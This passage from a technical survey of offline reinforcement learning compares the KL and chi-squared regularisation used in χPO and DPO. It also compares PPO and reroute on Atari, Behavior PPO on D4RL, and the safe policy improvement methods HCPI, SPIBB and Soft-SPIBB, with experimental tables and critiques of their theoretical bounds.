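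The difference is largest when λ is small. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio for an action can reach about exp(R/λ), where R is the largest possible reward. Adding the chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to 1 + R/λ, up to a constant factor. In the rare-action example with λ = 0.1, KL alone lets the probability rise to 0.957. Adding half the chi-squared divergence with the same weight, as Huang and colleagues do, keeps it to about 0.009.

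An example with four possible responses illustrates the problem. The dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, and the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.5, B and C 0.0005 each, and D the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner knows that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, and the learner may then choose the wrong one.

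When it does, the two penalties lead to the following true rewards. The reference policy earns 0.25, and always choosing A would earn 0.5.

| Weight λ | KL penalty alone | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.036 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The KL penalty works well in this example if λ is large enough, and at 0.145 it is slightly better than the combined penalty. But with a quarter of that weight, the policy puts almost all its probability on C. The combined penalty works at all three weights. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction in their appendix to argue that for some problems no value of λ makes the KL penalty alone competitive.

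Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from preferences without training a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself. They prove that, with high probability, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. For the reference itself, C is 1, so the bound also gives a form of safe policy improvement with the reference as baseline.

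The theorem requires that the learner's policy class contain the ideal regularised policy, and that preferences follow a standard model in which they depend only on the difference in reward. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

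| Weight λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard weight λ of 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a smaller λ. Part of this advantage comes from χPO's second penalty, which makes it restrict the policy more than DPO does at the same λ. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to poorly chosen settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

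### Is KL itself the problem?

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a KL penalty can be enough if the learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward before choosing a policy. When the learner estimates the reward for each action in each state separately, this allowance is proportional to 1/√(N_s β(a|s)), the same expression that Sarafian and colleagues started from. An action with little evidence then has to look much better than the alternatives before its probability rises.

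With these cautious estimates, the data need to cover only the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, not every policy the learner might consider. Zhao and colleagues prove that with chi-squared and other divergences that grow fast enough, the learner doesn't need cautious estimates or any particular coverage. Either the value estimates or the divergence can therefore make the update cautious. Cautious value estimates also account for rarely visited states, which reroute does not.

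Both results measure success by a regularised score, which is the reward minus the divergence penalty. The reference policy has no penalty, so any policy whose score is within a margin ζ of the best has a reward at most ζ below the reference's. But its reward may still be much lower than that of the best policy the data could support.

These analyses cover single decisions, where actions do not affect later states. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) covers tasks with random transitions between states, and *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) covers the forward direction of the KL divergence.

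*ARMOR* (2026), a study of language model training, argues that KL penalties fail for another reason: D_KL(π‖β) discourages responses that were unlikely under the reference but does little to stop the model from abandoning good responses that the reference used to give. Chi-squared divergence has the same weakness. If an update removes an action with probability 0.1 and scales up the others proportionally, D_KL(π‖β) is only 0.105 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.111, whereas TRPO's D_KL(β‖π) is infinite. The KL direction TRPO uses therefore protects against dropping an action entirely, as does the lower limit c_min in reroute.

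## What have experiments on fixed and mixed data found?

Published results vary. PPO lowered the score of an imitation policy in two of the four Atari games that Sarafian and colleagues tested. In the paper that introduced it, a later variant of PPO beat imitation on all 26 datasets, including several mixed ones, but that variant could check its progress in the real environment.

### Four Atari games

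In their main test, Sarafian and colleagues used about 1,000 crowdsourced human episodes for each of four games. They trained one network to imitate the pooled players and another to predict returns, then applied each improvement step to both networks. They also ran deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which learns the value of its own changing policy and is only loosely tied to the recorded actions.

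| Policy | Ms. Pacman | Q\*bert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players, average | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Imitation | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| Reroute, 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Reroute, 0.25 to 1.75 | 1,638 | 13,254 | 2,431 | 682 |
| Reroute, 0 to 2 | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Total variation, 0.25 | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
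| PPO, clip range 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |
| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

PPO scored 78% lower than imitation in Montezuma's Revenge and 19% lower in Space Invaders, matched it in Ms. Pacman, and scored 65% higher in Q\*bert. The total variation step scored lower than imitation in all four games. Reroute with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 scored higher than imitation in all four, although by only 2% in Ms. Pacman.

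The result also depends on the baseline. Imitation scored half the human average in Ms. Pacman, so every method in the table would fail there if the baseline were the average player. In Q\*bert, imitation scored two and a half times the human average. Sarafian and colleagues suggest that good episodes last longer in that game and so make up more of the pooled data.

### Two ways to ruin a policy

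The three reroute settings help explain PPO's losses. In Montezuma's Revenge, reroute with limits of 0 and 2 did almost as badly as PPO, even though no action's probability could more than double. Reroute with limits of 0.25 and 1.75 did better than any other policy in the table. The lower limit seems to be the important difference. PPO, the total variation step and reroute with a lower limit of 0 can all reduce an action's probability to zero, and all three scored below 500.

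Sarafian and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They found that PPO behaved much like reroute with limits of 0 and 2, and they infer that PPO tends to push the probability of actions with negative estimated advantages towards zero. If the estimate is wrong, the policy loses a useful action.

The largest loss in the study is weak evidence for the argument about rare actions becoming common. The chi-squared divergence, the measure of risk, is at most 1 under limits of 0 and 2 and at most 0.56 under limits of 0.25 and 1.75. These bounds differ by less than a factor of two, but the score was 81% lower.

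The results on Q\*bert better support the argument about rare actions. Reroute with limits of 0 and 2 can move up to half the probability in a state, twice as much as the total variation step, yet it scored 14,494 and the total variation step scored 5,089. Both can drop actions, but only the total variation step can make the policy take a very rare action a quarter of the time.

### What the Atari test leaves open

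Sarafian and colleagues did not run TRPO, so their test provides little evidence about it. TRPO's limit guards against dropping an action entirely, so TRPO might have avoided some of the damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

The evidence for PPO comes from one optimisation on fixed data. Sarafian and colleagues used a clip range of 0.5 to 1.5, much wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2. They calculated their own advantage estimates by subtracting the average action value in each state from a network's estimate of each action's value. They trained that network on full observed returns, so it could assign the wrong credit to early actions.

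Reroute and the total variation step calculated their policies' exact action probabilities at each decision during play, whereas PPO trained a network by gradient ascent. Some of PPO's losses could therefore come from training the network.

Two features of the data added errors for every method that used values:

- The learner clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, but the table gives scores in game points. In Ms. Pacman, for example, eating a ghost counted no more than eating a pellet. A policy could therefore improve on the reward it was trained to maximise and still lose points.
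- The players used a different Atari simulator from the one in the tests. Their recorded actions were about two frames out of step with the screen, and the size of the offset varied. Sarafian and colleagues corrected for it as well as they could.

The score table has no standard errors. The losses in Montezuma's Revenge are probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 678 to 547 in Space Invaders is harder to judge. Four games are also too few to estimate how often PPO would do harm on data like these.

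Sarafian and colleagues also compared the steps on a two-action bandit where the learner kept collecting its own data. When the worse action had the noisier reward, all the methods converged quickly. When the better action was noisier, reroute did best early on, followed by a penalty on D_KL(new‖old), and both beat PPO, total variation and always choosing the action that looked better. Their lead faded if the learner averaged its whole history, but lasted if it used a fixed learning rate, which gives older rewards less weight. The effect of limiting policy change therefore depended on the quality of the value estimates.

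### The case for PPO on fixed data

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue almost the opposite of Sarafian and colleagues, writing that some on-policy algorithms "are naturally able to solve offline RL". Offline methods often fail because they overestimate the value of actions that are not in the data. PPO discourages large moves away from the old policy, which should help to prevent this. Their algorithm, Behavior PPO, is unrelated to the BPPO of Trivedi and colleagues.

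They start from the performance difference identity. Let β̂ be the imitation policy, which they call the estimated behaviour policy, and let m be the largest total variation between π and β̂ in any state. Their bound is

J(π) − J(β̂) ≥ G_D(π) − 4γεm × Σ_s ρ_β̂(s) TV(s) − 2γεm × Σ_s ρ_D(s) [1 − β̂(a|s)].

G_D(π) is the surrogate gain calculated on the states in the dataset, ρ_D is how often those states appear (with later visits discounted), and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The first term is the familiar penalty for a change in state visits. The second penalty is new and is meant to cover the mismatch between the imitation policy and the data. It depends on the probability the imitation policy gives to the recorded action a.

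Zhuang and colleagues treat this mismatch as a constant and conclude that the learner can improve the policy by raising the surrogate while keeping m small. But the second penalty multiplies the mismatch by m, and the surrogate gain also shrinks in proportion to m. If the penalty is larger than the gain, taking a smaller step does not help.

The printed bound is also missing a factor of 1/(1−γ) in both penalties. It uses a lemma from Achiam and colleagues that assumes visit frequencies add up to 1, but here they add up to 1/(1−γ). With that factor restored, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the imitation policy gives the recorded actions an average probability above about 99% at γ = 0.99, or 89% at γ = 0.9. The delivery robot took the road on 90% of its trips and the shortcut on 10%, so even a perfect imitation policy would give the recorded actions at the junction an average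 probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

A perfect imitation policy has no mismatch with its data, so for such a policy the term measures only how varied the recorded behaviour was. Mixed data are usually varied, so the bound is least useful for them. All the tests in the paper use continuous actions, for which β̂(a|s) is a probability density and can exceed 1, so the term does not measure a distance in those tests.

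The bound assumes exact advantages and leaves out the improvement penalty, so it does not address the theoretical objection from Sarafian and colleagues. The case for Behavior PPO therefore depends on its experiments.

### How Behavior PPO works

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train an imitation policy on the pooled data. This is the first reference policy.
2. Estimate its action values with SARSA, a method that adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next recorded action. Estimate its state values separately by fitting the observed returns.
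3. Take states from the dataset, sample actions from the reference policy, and update the new policy with PPO's clipped objective.
4. If the new policy has a higher return than the reference policy, make it the new reference.
5. Repeat, narrowing the clip range after each update for the first 200 updates.

Most tasks started with a clip setting of 0.25. The paper's objective allows twice that amount on each side of 1, so the initial range was 0.5 to 1.5, as in the Atari test. Zhuang and colleagues multiplied the setting by 0.96 at each update, so after 200 updates the range was only about 0.9999 to 1.0001.

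This narrowing was essential in some tasks because PPO's usual clipping was not enough on its own to keep the policy close to the data. Without the narrowing, the probability ratio between the new policy and the imitation policy could leave the initial range, and training sometimes crashed. Narrowing the range too fast could also cause a crash.

The algorithm also gives negative advantages less weight than positive ones. On the simulated walking and running tasks, a negative advantage counted one-ninth as much as a positive one of the same size, and on the other tasks three-sevenths as much. Zhuang and colleagues found that the lower weight worked better on the three tasks where they tested it. Giving negative advantages less weight reduces the pressure to abandon actions that look bad, and that pressure seems to have been PPO's main problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

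Step 4 is a more serious problem because the dataset does not contain the new policy's return. Zhuang and colleagues measured it by running the policy in the real environment. Lei, He and colleagues (2023), in *Uni-O4*, a follow-up that shares an author with Behavior PPO, write that the method "heavily relies on online evaluation", which brings the risk and cost that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Zhuang and colleagues also used a grid search to tune the settings separately for some tasks. They acknowledge that most offline methods use the environment for tuning because no satisfactory alternative exists.

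The check in step 4 stops a worse policy from becoming the next reference, but it does not undo a bad update, so training could still crash. The check also gives the learner information that Sarafian and colleagues' PPO step did not have, so the results do not show what PPO can do with a fixed dataset alone.

### Scores on mixed robot data

Zhuang and colleagues tested Behavior PPO on D4RL, a widely used collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. For three robots, it includes the following kinds of data:

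- Medium data come from a single, partly trained policy.
- Medium-replay data are everything an agent recorded while training up to that level, so they mix many successive policies.
- Medium-expert data combine equal amounts from a medium policy and an expert.

The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Imitation | Behavior PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.5 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 0.2 |
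| Hopper, medium | 61.3 ± 3.2 | 93.9 ± 3.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.2 ± 4.6 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.1 ± 0.1 | 41.0 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 66.0 ± 18.3 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 33.4 ± 11.2 | 77.6 ± 7.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 ± 8.5 | 92.5 ± 1.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.9 ± 7.7 | 112.8 ± 1.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.7 ± 3.5 | 113.1 ± 2.4 |

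The average gain was 25.5 points on the six mixed datasets and 14.2 on the three medium ones. Policies still improved on the mixed data here, and probably had more room to improve, because imitating a mixture copies the weak policies along with the strong ones.

Behavior PPO also beat imitation on all 17 other datasets, which cover robot-hand, kitchen and maze tasks. On the four datasets of human demonstrations with the robot hand, the total score rose from 71.5 with imitation to 163.4 with Behavior PPO. On four of the six maze datasets, the imitation policy learned only from successful trajectories, so Behavior PPO started from a policy that was better than the average behaviour in the data.

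The paper does not give the results of individual runs, but if its ± figures are standard deviations, they limit how low any run could have scored. Among five scores, none can be more than two standard deviations from the average, so on seven of the nine datasets in the table, no run could have scored below the imitation policy's average. The exceptions are HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, where the average gain was less than one point. Even on the other seven, we can't tell whether each run improved on its own starting policy. On Hopper medium-replay, for example, the imitation scores varied a lot between runs.

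Lei and colleagues tried to remove the need for the real environment. Their method, Uni-O4, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, simulates each new policy in that model, and adds up the estimated values of the actions it takes. It replaces the reference policy only if this total rises. It also trains several different imitation policies, because one may represent a varied dataset poorly. Lei and colleagues report that Uni-O4 performs better offline than Behavior PPO.

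The paper claims that this check guarantees monotonic improvement, but that is too strong. Its theorem limits the error that the learned model introduces into the sum of action values. This sum isn't the return, because each action value already includes later rewards, so adding them counts those rewards several times. A policy could raise the sum by staying near a reward for longer without ever collecting it.

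### Is one improvement step safer than many?

Improving the policy only once can also limit the damage from wrong value estimates. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the values of the behaviour policy and then made a single constrained update to it. This simple method beat the published results of repeated-update methods on a large part of D4RL.

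Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an explanation similar to the reason for the improvement penalty. After the first update, the learner has to estimate the value of a policy that did not produce the data. These estimates are noisier, and each further update favours the actions whose values the learner has overestimated. They also suspect that the environments and behaviour policies in the benchmark happened to suit a single update. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that repeated updates can generally find better policies where they exploit these errors less severely.

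In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, Behavior PPO did better than a version that made only one improvement step, so further updates were useful. Behavior PPO reused the imitation policy's advantages throughout, and a version that re-estimated the values for each new policy did clearly worse. The number of policy updates may therefore matter less than how often the learner relies on values for policies it has no data from.

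*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) re-examined the question on nine D4RL datasets, with four training runs for each setting. It compared one step of TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value minus a penalty on the squared distance from recorded actions, with a chain of four smaller steps, where each new policy stays close to the one before it. Both had the same total step budget, a setting that determines how weak the penalty is. Here "one step" means one move away from the data, because TD3+BC keeps updating its value estimates as the policy changes.

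| Total step budget | Mean score, one step | Mean score, four steps | Results below 20, one step | Results below 20, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

When the budget was small, the number of steps hardly mattered. In the upper two budget ranges combined, four steps failed much less often than one, with 25.0% of results below 20 compared with 53.7%.

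A control experiment by Choi and colleagues contradicts the idea that moving the reference policy makes updates safer. When they kept the later policies close to the first one instead, the results were about the same on average, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Another difference is that the first policy in a chain of four moves only a quarter of the budget, and the learner uses that policy to estimate future values. The estimates may therefore stay closer to the data, although Choi and colleagues did not establish that they were more accurate.

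Other experiments used a method whose value estimates do not depend on the new policy. Longer chains of steps helped on some datasets but collapsed on two expert datasets where a single step still worked well. None of the experiments tested PPO.

### How often do offline methods fall below the data?

A score below 20 is a rough sign of failure, but it doesn't show whether the learned policy is worse than the one that produced the data. Such a score is far below that of the policy behind an expert dataset, but it might not be below the average for medium-replay data, which include early and very poor play.

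Zhuang and colleagues list results for their imitation policy and four other offline methods on 20 datasets, not counting the mazes. Two of the four are TD3+BC and the one-step method from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The others are conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions.

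| Method | Datasets where the average score is below imitation |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 11 of 20 |
| One-step improvement | 8 of 20 |
| CQL | 6 of 20 |
| IQL | 4 of 20 |
| Behavior PPO | 0 of 20 |

The four other methods scored below imitation in 29 of 80 comparisons, six of them by less than one point. This happened in 6 of the 36 comparisons on walking and running tasks, where trained agents produced the data, and in 23 of the 44 on hand and kitchen tasks, where the data came wholly or partly from people. All four methods have some protection against straying from the data, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

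The comparison is uneven. Most scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, and some are from Zhuang and colleagues' reruns. Behavior PPO had tuned settings and access to the real environment.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets. No method was best on every dataset, and proper tuning often changed the ranking. Imitation was much more competitive after tuning than in earlier comparisons. A method that seems to improve on the data may therefore only have beaten a poorly tuned imitation policy.

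Omi and colleagues also use a scale better suited to this question, on which 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the average return of the trajectories in the dataset. For mixed data, any score below 1 means the new policy did worse than the contributors did on average. One of their two main measures is the average shortfall from 1, but the same value could come from a few large losses or many small ones. None of the ten methods is TRPO or PPO.

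### What could explain the different results?

The Atari test and the Behavior PPO study differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | PPO on Atari | Behavior PPO on D4RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Anonymous players of very different skill | Trained agents, scripted controllers and human demonstrators |
| Action values | Full observed returns | One-step estimates with SARSA |
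| Clip range | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 at first in most tasks, then almost zero width |
| Negative advantages | Full weight | One-ninth or three-sevenths of the weight of positive ones |
| Number of reference policies | One | Many |
| Test in the real environment before changing the reference | No | Yes |

Part of the explanation is probably coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions the new policy will need. A medium-replay dataset comes from one agent whose behaviour changed gradually, so the agent's successive policies overlap. Crowdsourced players may have little behaviour in common, and some useful actions may appear in only a few episodes.

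The difference may be due to a schedule that soon stopped Behavior PPO from making large changes, which the Atari step lacked. The initial clip range does not explain it, because it was the same in most tasks. The lower weight on negative advantages may have mattered as much as the schedule, given how badly the Atari policies did when they could drop actions entirely.

The effect of the value estimates is less clear. SARSA gives an early action less credit for a contributor's later skill than full returns do, but doesn't remove the problem, because the next recorded action also carries information about who was acting. In the example with an expert and a novice, the next action is the last one, so SARSA has the same error as full returns. The effect should be small in medium-replay data and could be much larger in data from a crowd.

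Separating these explanations would require running Behavior PPO on the Atari data without access to the game, then adding the narrowing clip range, the lower weight on negative advantages and the one-step values one at a time. The same experiment on D4RL would need to omit the real-environment check and report how many runs ended below the average return of their data.

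## How do methods built around a baseline avoid doing worse?

Behavior PPO avoided settling on a worse policy by running each candidate in the real environment, which a learner with only logged data can't do. Researchers have tried three substitutes: testing the candidate on held-out data, planning for the worst environment consistent with the data, and copying the baseline wherever there is little data. Each starts from a single baseline policy whose action probabilities the learner knows. In most of this work, the baseline also collected the data.

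### Testing a policy before adopting it

Thomas and colleagues treat an improvement as a hypothesis to test. The user chooses the lowest acceptable return, for example the baseline's, and an accepted failure probability δ. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), has four steps:

1. Split the trajectories into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a promising candidate policy.
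3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, which is a number that the true return exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the lowest acceptable return. Otherwise, report that there is no solution, so the baseline stays in use.

The split is necessary because a candidate can look good in the training data partly by luck. The test set was not used to choose the candidate, so the same luck is unlikely to recur there.

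Step 3 uses importance sampling, which multiplies each test trajectory's return by the probability ratios of all the actions in it. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, provided the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to put a lower confidence bound on such an estimate.

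Suppose the delivery robot's candidate takes the shortcut half the time instead of one time in ten. A road trip then contributes 0.56 × 6 = 3.3 to the average, a successful shortcut trip contributes 5 × 9 = 45, and a failed one contributes 0. These contributions have the correct expected value, 6.60, but their standard deviation is 11.3. With δ = 0.05 and a normal approximation, the test set needs about 1,500 trips for even a 50% chance that the bound reaches the baseline's 6.12. With Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the values lie between 0 and 45, it needs about 13,000.

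Longer tasks are much harder because the ratios multiply. Each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the policies. Reroute with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 allows a divergence of at most 0.25 in each state. If the divergence is that large in every state, the average squared weight is about 9 after ten steps and 70,000 after fifty. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount of data these methods need can grow exponentially with task length.

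The failure probability also covers only one use of the test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's bound on the probability of accepting a bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

HCPI accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so one doubtful change can make it reject several good ones. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh wanted to decide state by state, using the learned policy where the data are good and the baseline elsewhere.

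Their method estimates how the environment responds to each action from the frequencies in the log. It also calculates how far each estimate could be from the truth, which depends on how often the action appears. Every model of the environment within these error limits counts as plausible, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true one is among them. The method then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

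max over policies π of [ min over plausible models M of ( J_M(π) − J_M(baseline) ) ].

The baseline scores 0 in every model, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true model is one of the plausible ones, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline. TRPO's theorem relies on the same argument, since the old policy is one of the candidates.

Both policies need to be evaluated under the same model. A simpler test, which compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case, can reject a better policy. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the task ends in a region worth either +10 or −10, and the data don't show which. The candidate behaves like the baseline there but earns 1 more beforehand. Its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, so the simpler test rejects it, even though it earns 1 more under either model. The test would also reject the baseline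 compared with itself, because the baseline's worst case is −10.

The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose one change gains 1 under the first of two plausible models and 0 under the second, and another change does the reverse. Either change alone could gain nothing, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

This precision makes the problem hard to solve. Petrik and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. Their practical version makes the problem tractable by assuming that the model is exactly right for the baseline's own actions. They argue that this is reasonable because a log produced by the baseline contains many examples of those actions.

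Petrik and colleagues tested the method on a grid model of customers using a website and on buying and selling electricity with a battery. It improved on the baseline even with few samples. On the grid, planning as if the estimated model were exact could do much worse than the baseline. These results are averages over 40 runs on the grid and five with the battery, so they don't show how bad individual runs were.

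Laroche and colleagues object more fundamentally that if the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, assuming its actions have no model error means ignoring uncertainty altogether. The practical version needs a separate safety test to keep a guarantee, and that test failed every time in their experiments, so they left the method out of their comparisons.

Ordinary robust planning maximises a policy's worst-case return without comparing it to the baseline. In tests on a small grid, it produced policies that stayed in the middle, where the log had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. A policy can therefore avoid uncertainty and still do worse than the baseline.

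### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, gives up the search for the best guaranteed gain. It changes the baseline only where the log has enough examples. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not estimating values one step at a time. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state of the log.
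2. Mark every state–action pair with a count below a threshold N∧ as uncertain.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the observed frequencies.
4. Start from the baseline and calculate the current policy's action values in that model.
5. In each state, give uncertain actions exactly their baseline probabilities. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.
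6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 5 with four actions. The last column shows a variant that may lower an uncertain action's probability but not raise it.

| Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

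The fourth action looks best, but neither version makes it more likely. SPIBB can move probability only between actions that have enough data, so it can change the policy only in states with at least two such actions.

In the example with one trial of a rare action and 999 of a common one, a threshold of 10 keeps the rare action's probability at 0.001, which leaves 0.999 for the common action. The policy doesn't change, so it loses nothing, whereas reroute would lose 0.005.

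### What the SPIBB theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that SPIBB returns satisfies

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − 4V/(1−γ) × √[ (2/N∧) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ] + G.

V is the largest possible absolute return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model. The logarithm is outside the square root in the paper's main text but inside it in the proof.

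The new policy still takes uncertain actions, and the model may be badly wrong about them, which makes the proof difficult. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a well-sampled action and any uncertain actions that follow it as one long action. The new policy takes those uncertain actions exactly as often as the baseline does, and the baseline produced the log, so the log already contains at least about N∧ examples of each long action, in the right proportions.

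The rest follows in three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated effects of every long action are within ε of the truth, where ε is the square root in the theorem.
2. The return of any policy that SPIBB is allowed to choose therefore differs between the estimated and true environments by at most 2εV/(1−γ).
3. The baseline is one of the allowed policies, and SPIBB chooses the best of them in the estimated model. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline there, and the two estimation errors together can reduce its advantage by at most 4εV/(1−γ).

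Unlike TRPO's theorem, this one covers errors in the estimates. It does not limit how far the policy moves where data are plentiful, because the learner plans with the new policy's state visits instead of the old policy's.

### The threshold in theory and in practice

If we ignore G and accept a shortfall of ζ, the theorem requires

N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

Laroche and colleagues' main test is a grid of 25 states with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, so V is 1. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. If we accept a shortfall of 0.1, half of the possible improvement, and set δ = 0.05, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6. SPIBB therefore needs about 33 million examples of an action in a state before it may change that action's probability there.

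The thresholds in the experiments were mostly between 5 and 20. At N∧ = 20, the theorem allows a shortfall of about 128, minus G, in a task where every policy scores between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore gives no protection at the thresholds people use. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a proof could halve the error in step 2, but that would only lower the requirement to about 8 million.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found the same gap on Wet Chicken, a task with 25 states and five actions in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. Their baseline scored about 30. For a shortfall of at most 8, they calculate a threshold of 1,832,114, but the threshold that performed best in their tests was 7. They state δ = 0.05, which gives a threshold of about 2.07 million; the figure they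 report matches δ = 0.95.

A threshold far below the theoretical one can still be sensible, because the theorem covers the worst possible environment. The robot needs about 25 shortcut trips to rank the shortcut above the road with 95% probability, whereas the theorem would require well over 100 million to limit the shortfall to 0.12. With a threshold of 10, the robot can act on eleven shortcut trips, which give the correct ranking about 84% of the time. That is still too low for a δ of 0.05 if no loss is acceptable.

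### A budget for uncertain changes

SPIBB treats an action just below the threshold completely differently from one just above it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. In their method, Soft-SPIBB, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε

in every state, where β is the baseline and e(s, a) is an error limit proportional to 1/√N for an action with N examples. Here ε is the budget, which the user chooses. Moving probability onto an action with one example uses ten times as much of it as moving the same amount onto an action with 100.

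In the robot's log of fifty trips, the error limits at δ = 0.05 are about 1.42 for the shortcut and 0.47 for the road. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of about 5 percentage points of probability between the two routes. With 5,000 trips in the same proportions, the same budget would allow a shift of about 53 points.

The exact version of Soft-SPIBB solves a small linear programme in each state. A faster version takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and moves it to the action with the most estimated improvement per unit of error. It repeats this with the next-worst action until it has used up the error budget.

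Soft-SPIBB resembles a trust region that allows larger changes where there is more data. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that TRPO and PPO don't work well on a fixed dataset, whichever policy they limit changes against. Limiting changes from the baseline makes them too conservative, even where data are plentiful. If they instead limit each change from the latest policy, repeated updates eventually reach the policy that looks best in the estimated model, as they would with no limit. Behavior PPO avoids this second problem by shrinking its clip range.

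Nadjahi and colleagues gave two guarantees. The first applies if the new policy's estimated expected advantage over the baseline is at least zero in every state. The budget then directly limits the improvement penalty, and the loss is at most εV/(1−γ). A single round of policy improvement meets this condition in their analysis, but the full algorithm runs many rounds and may not meet it.

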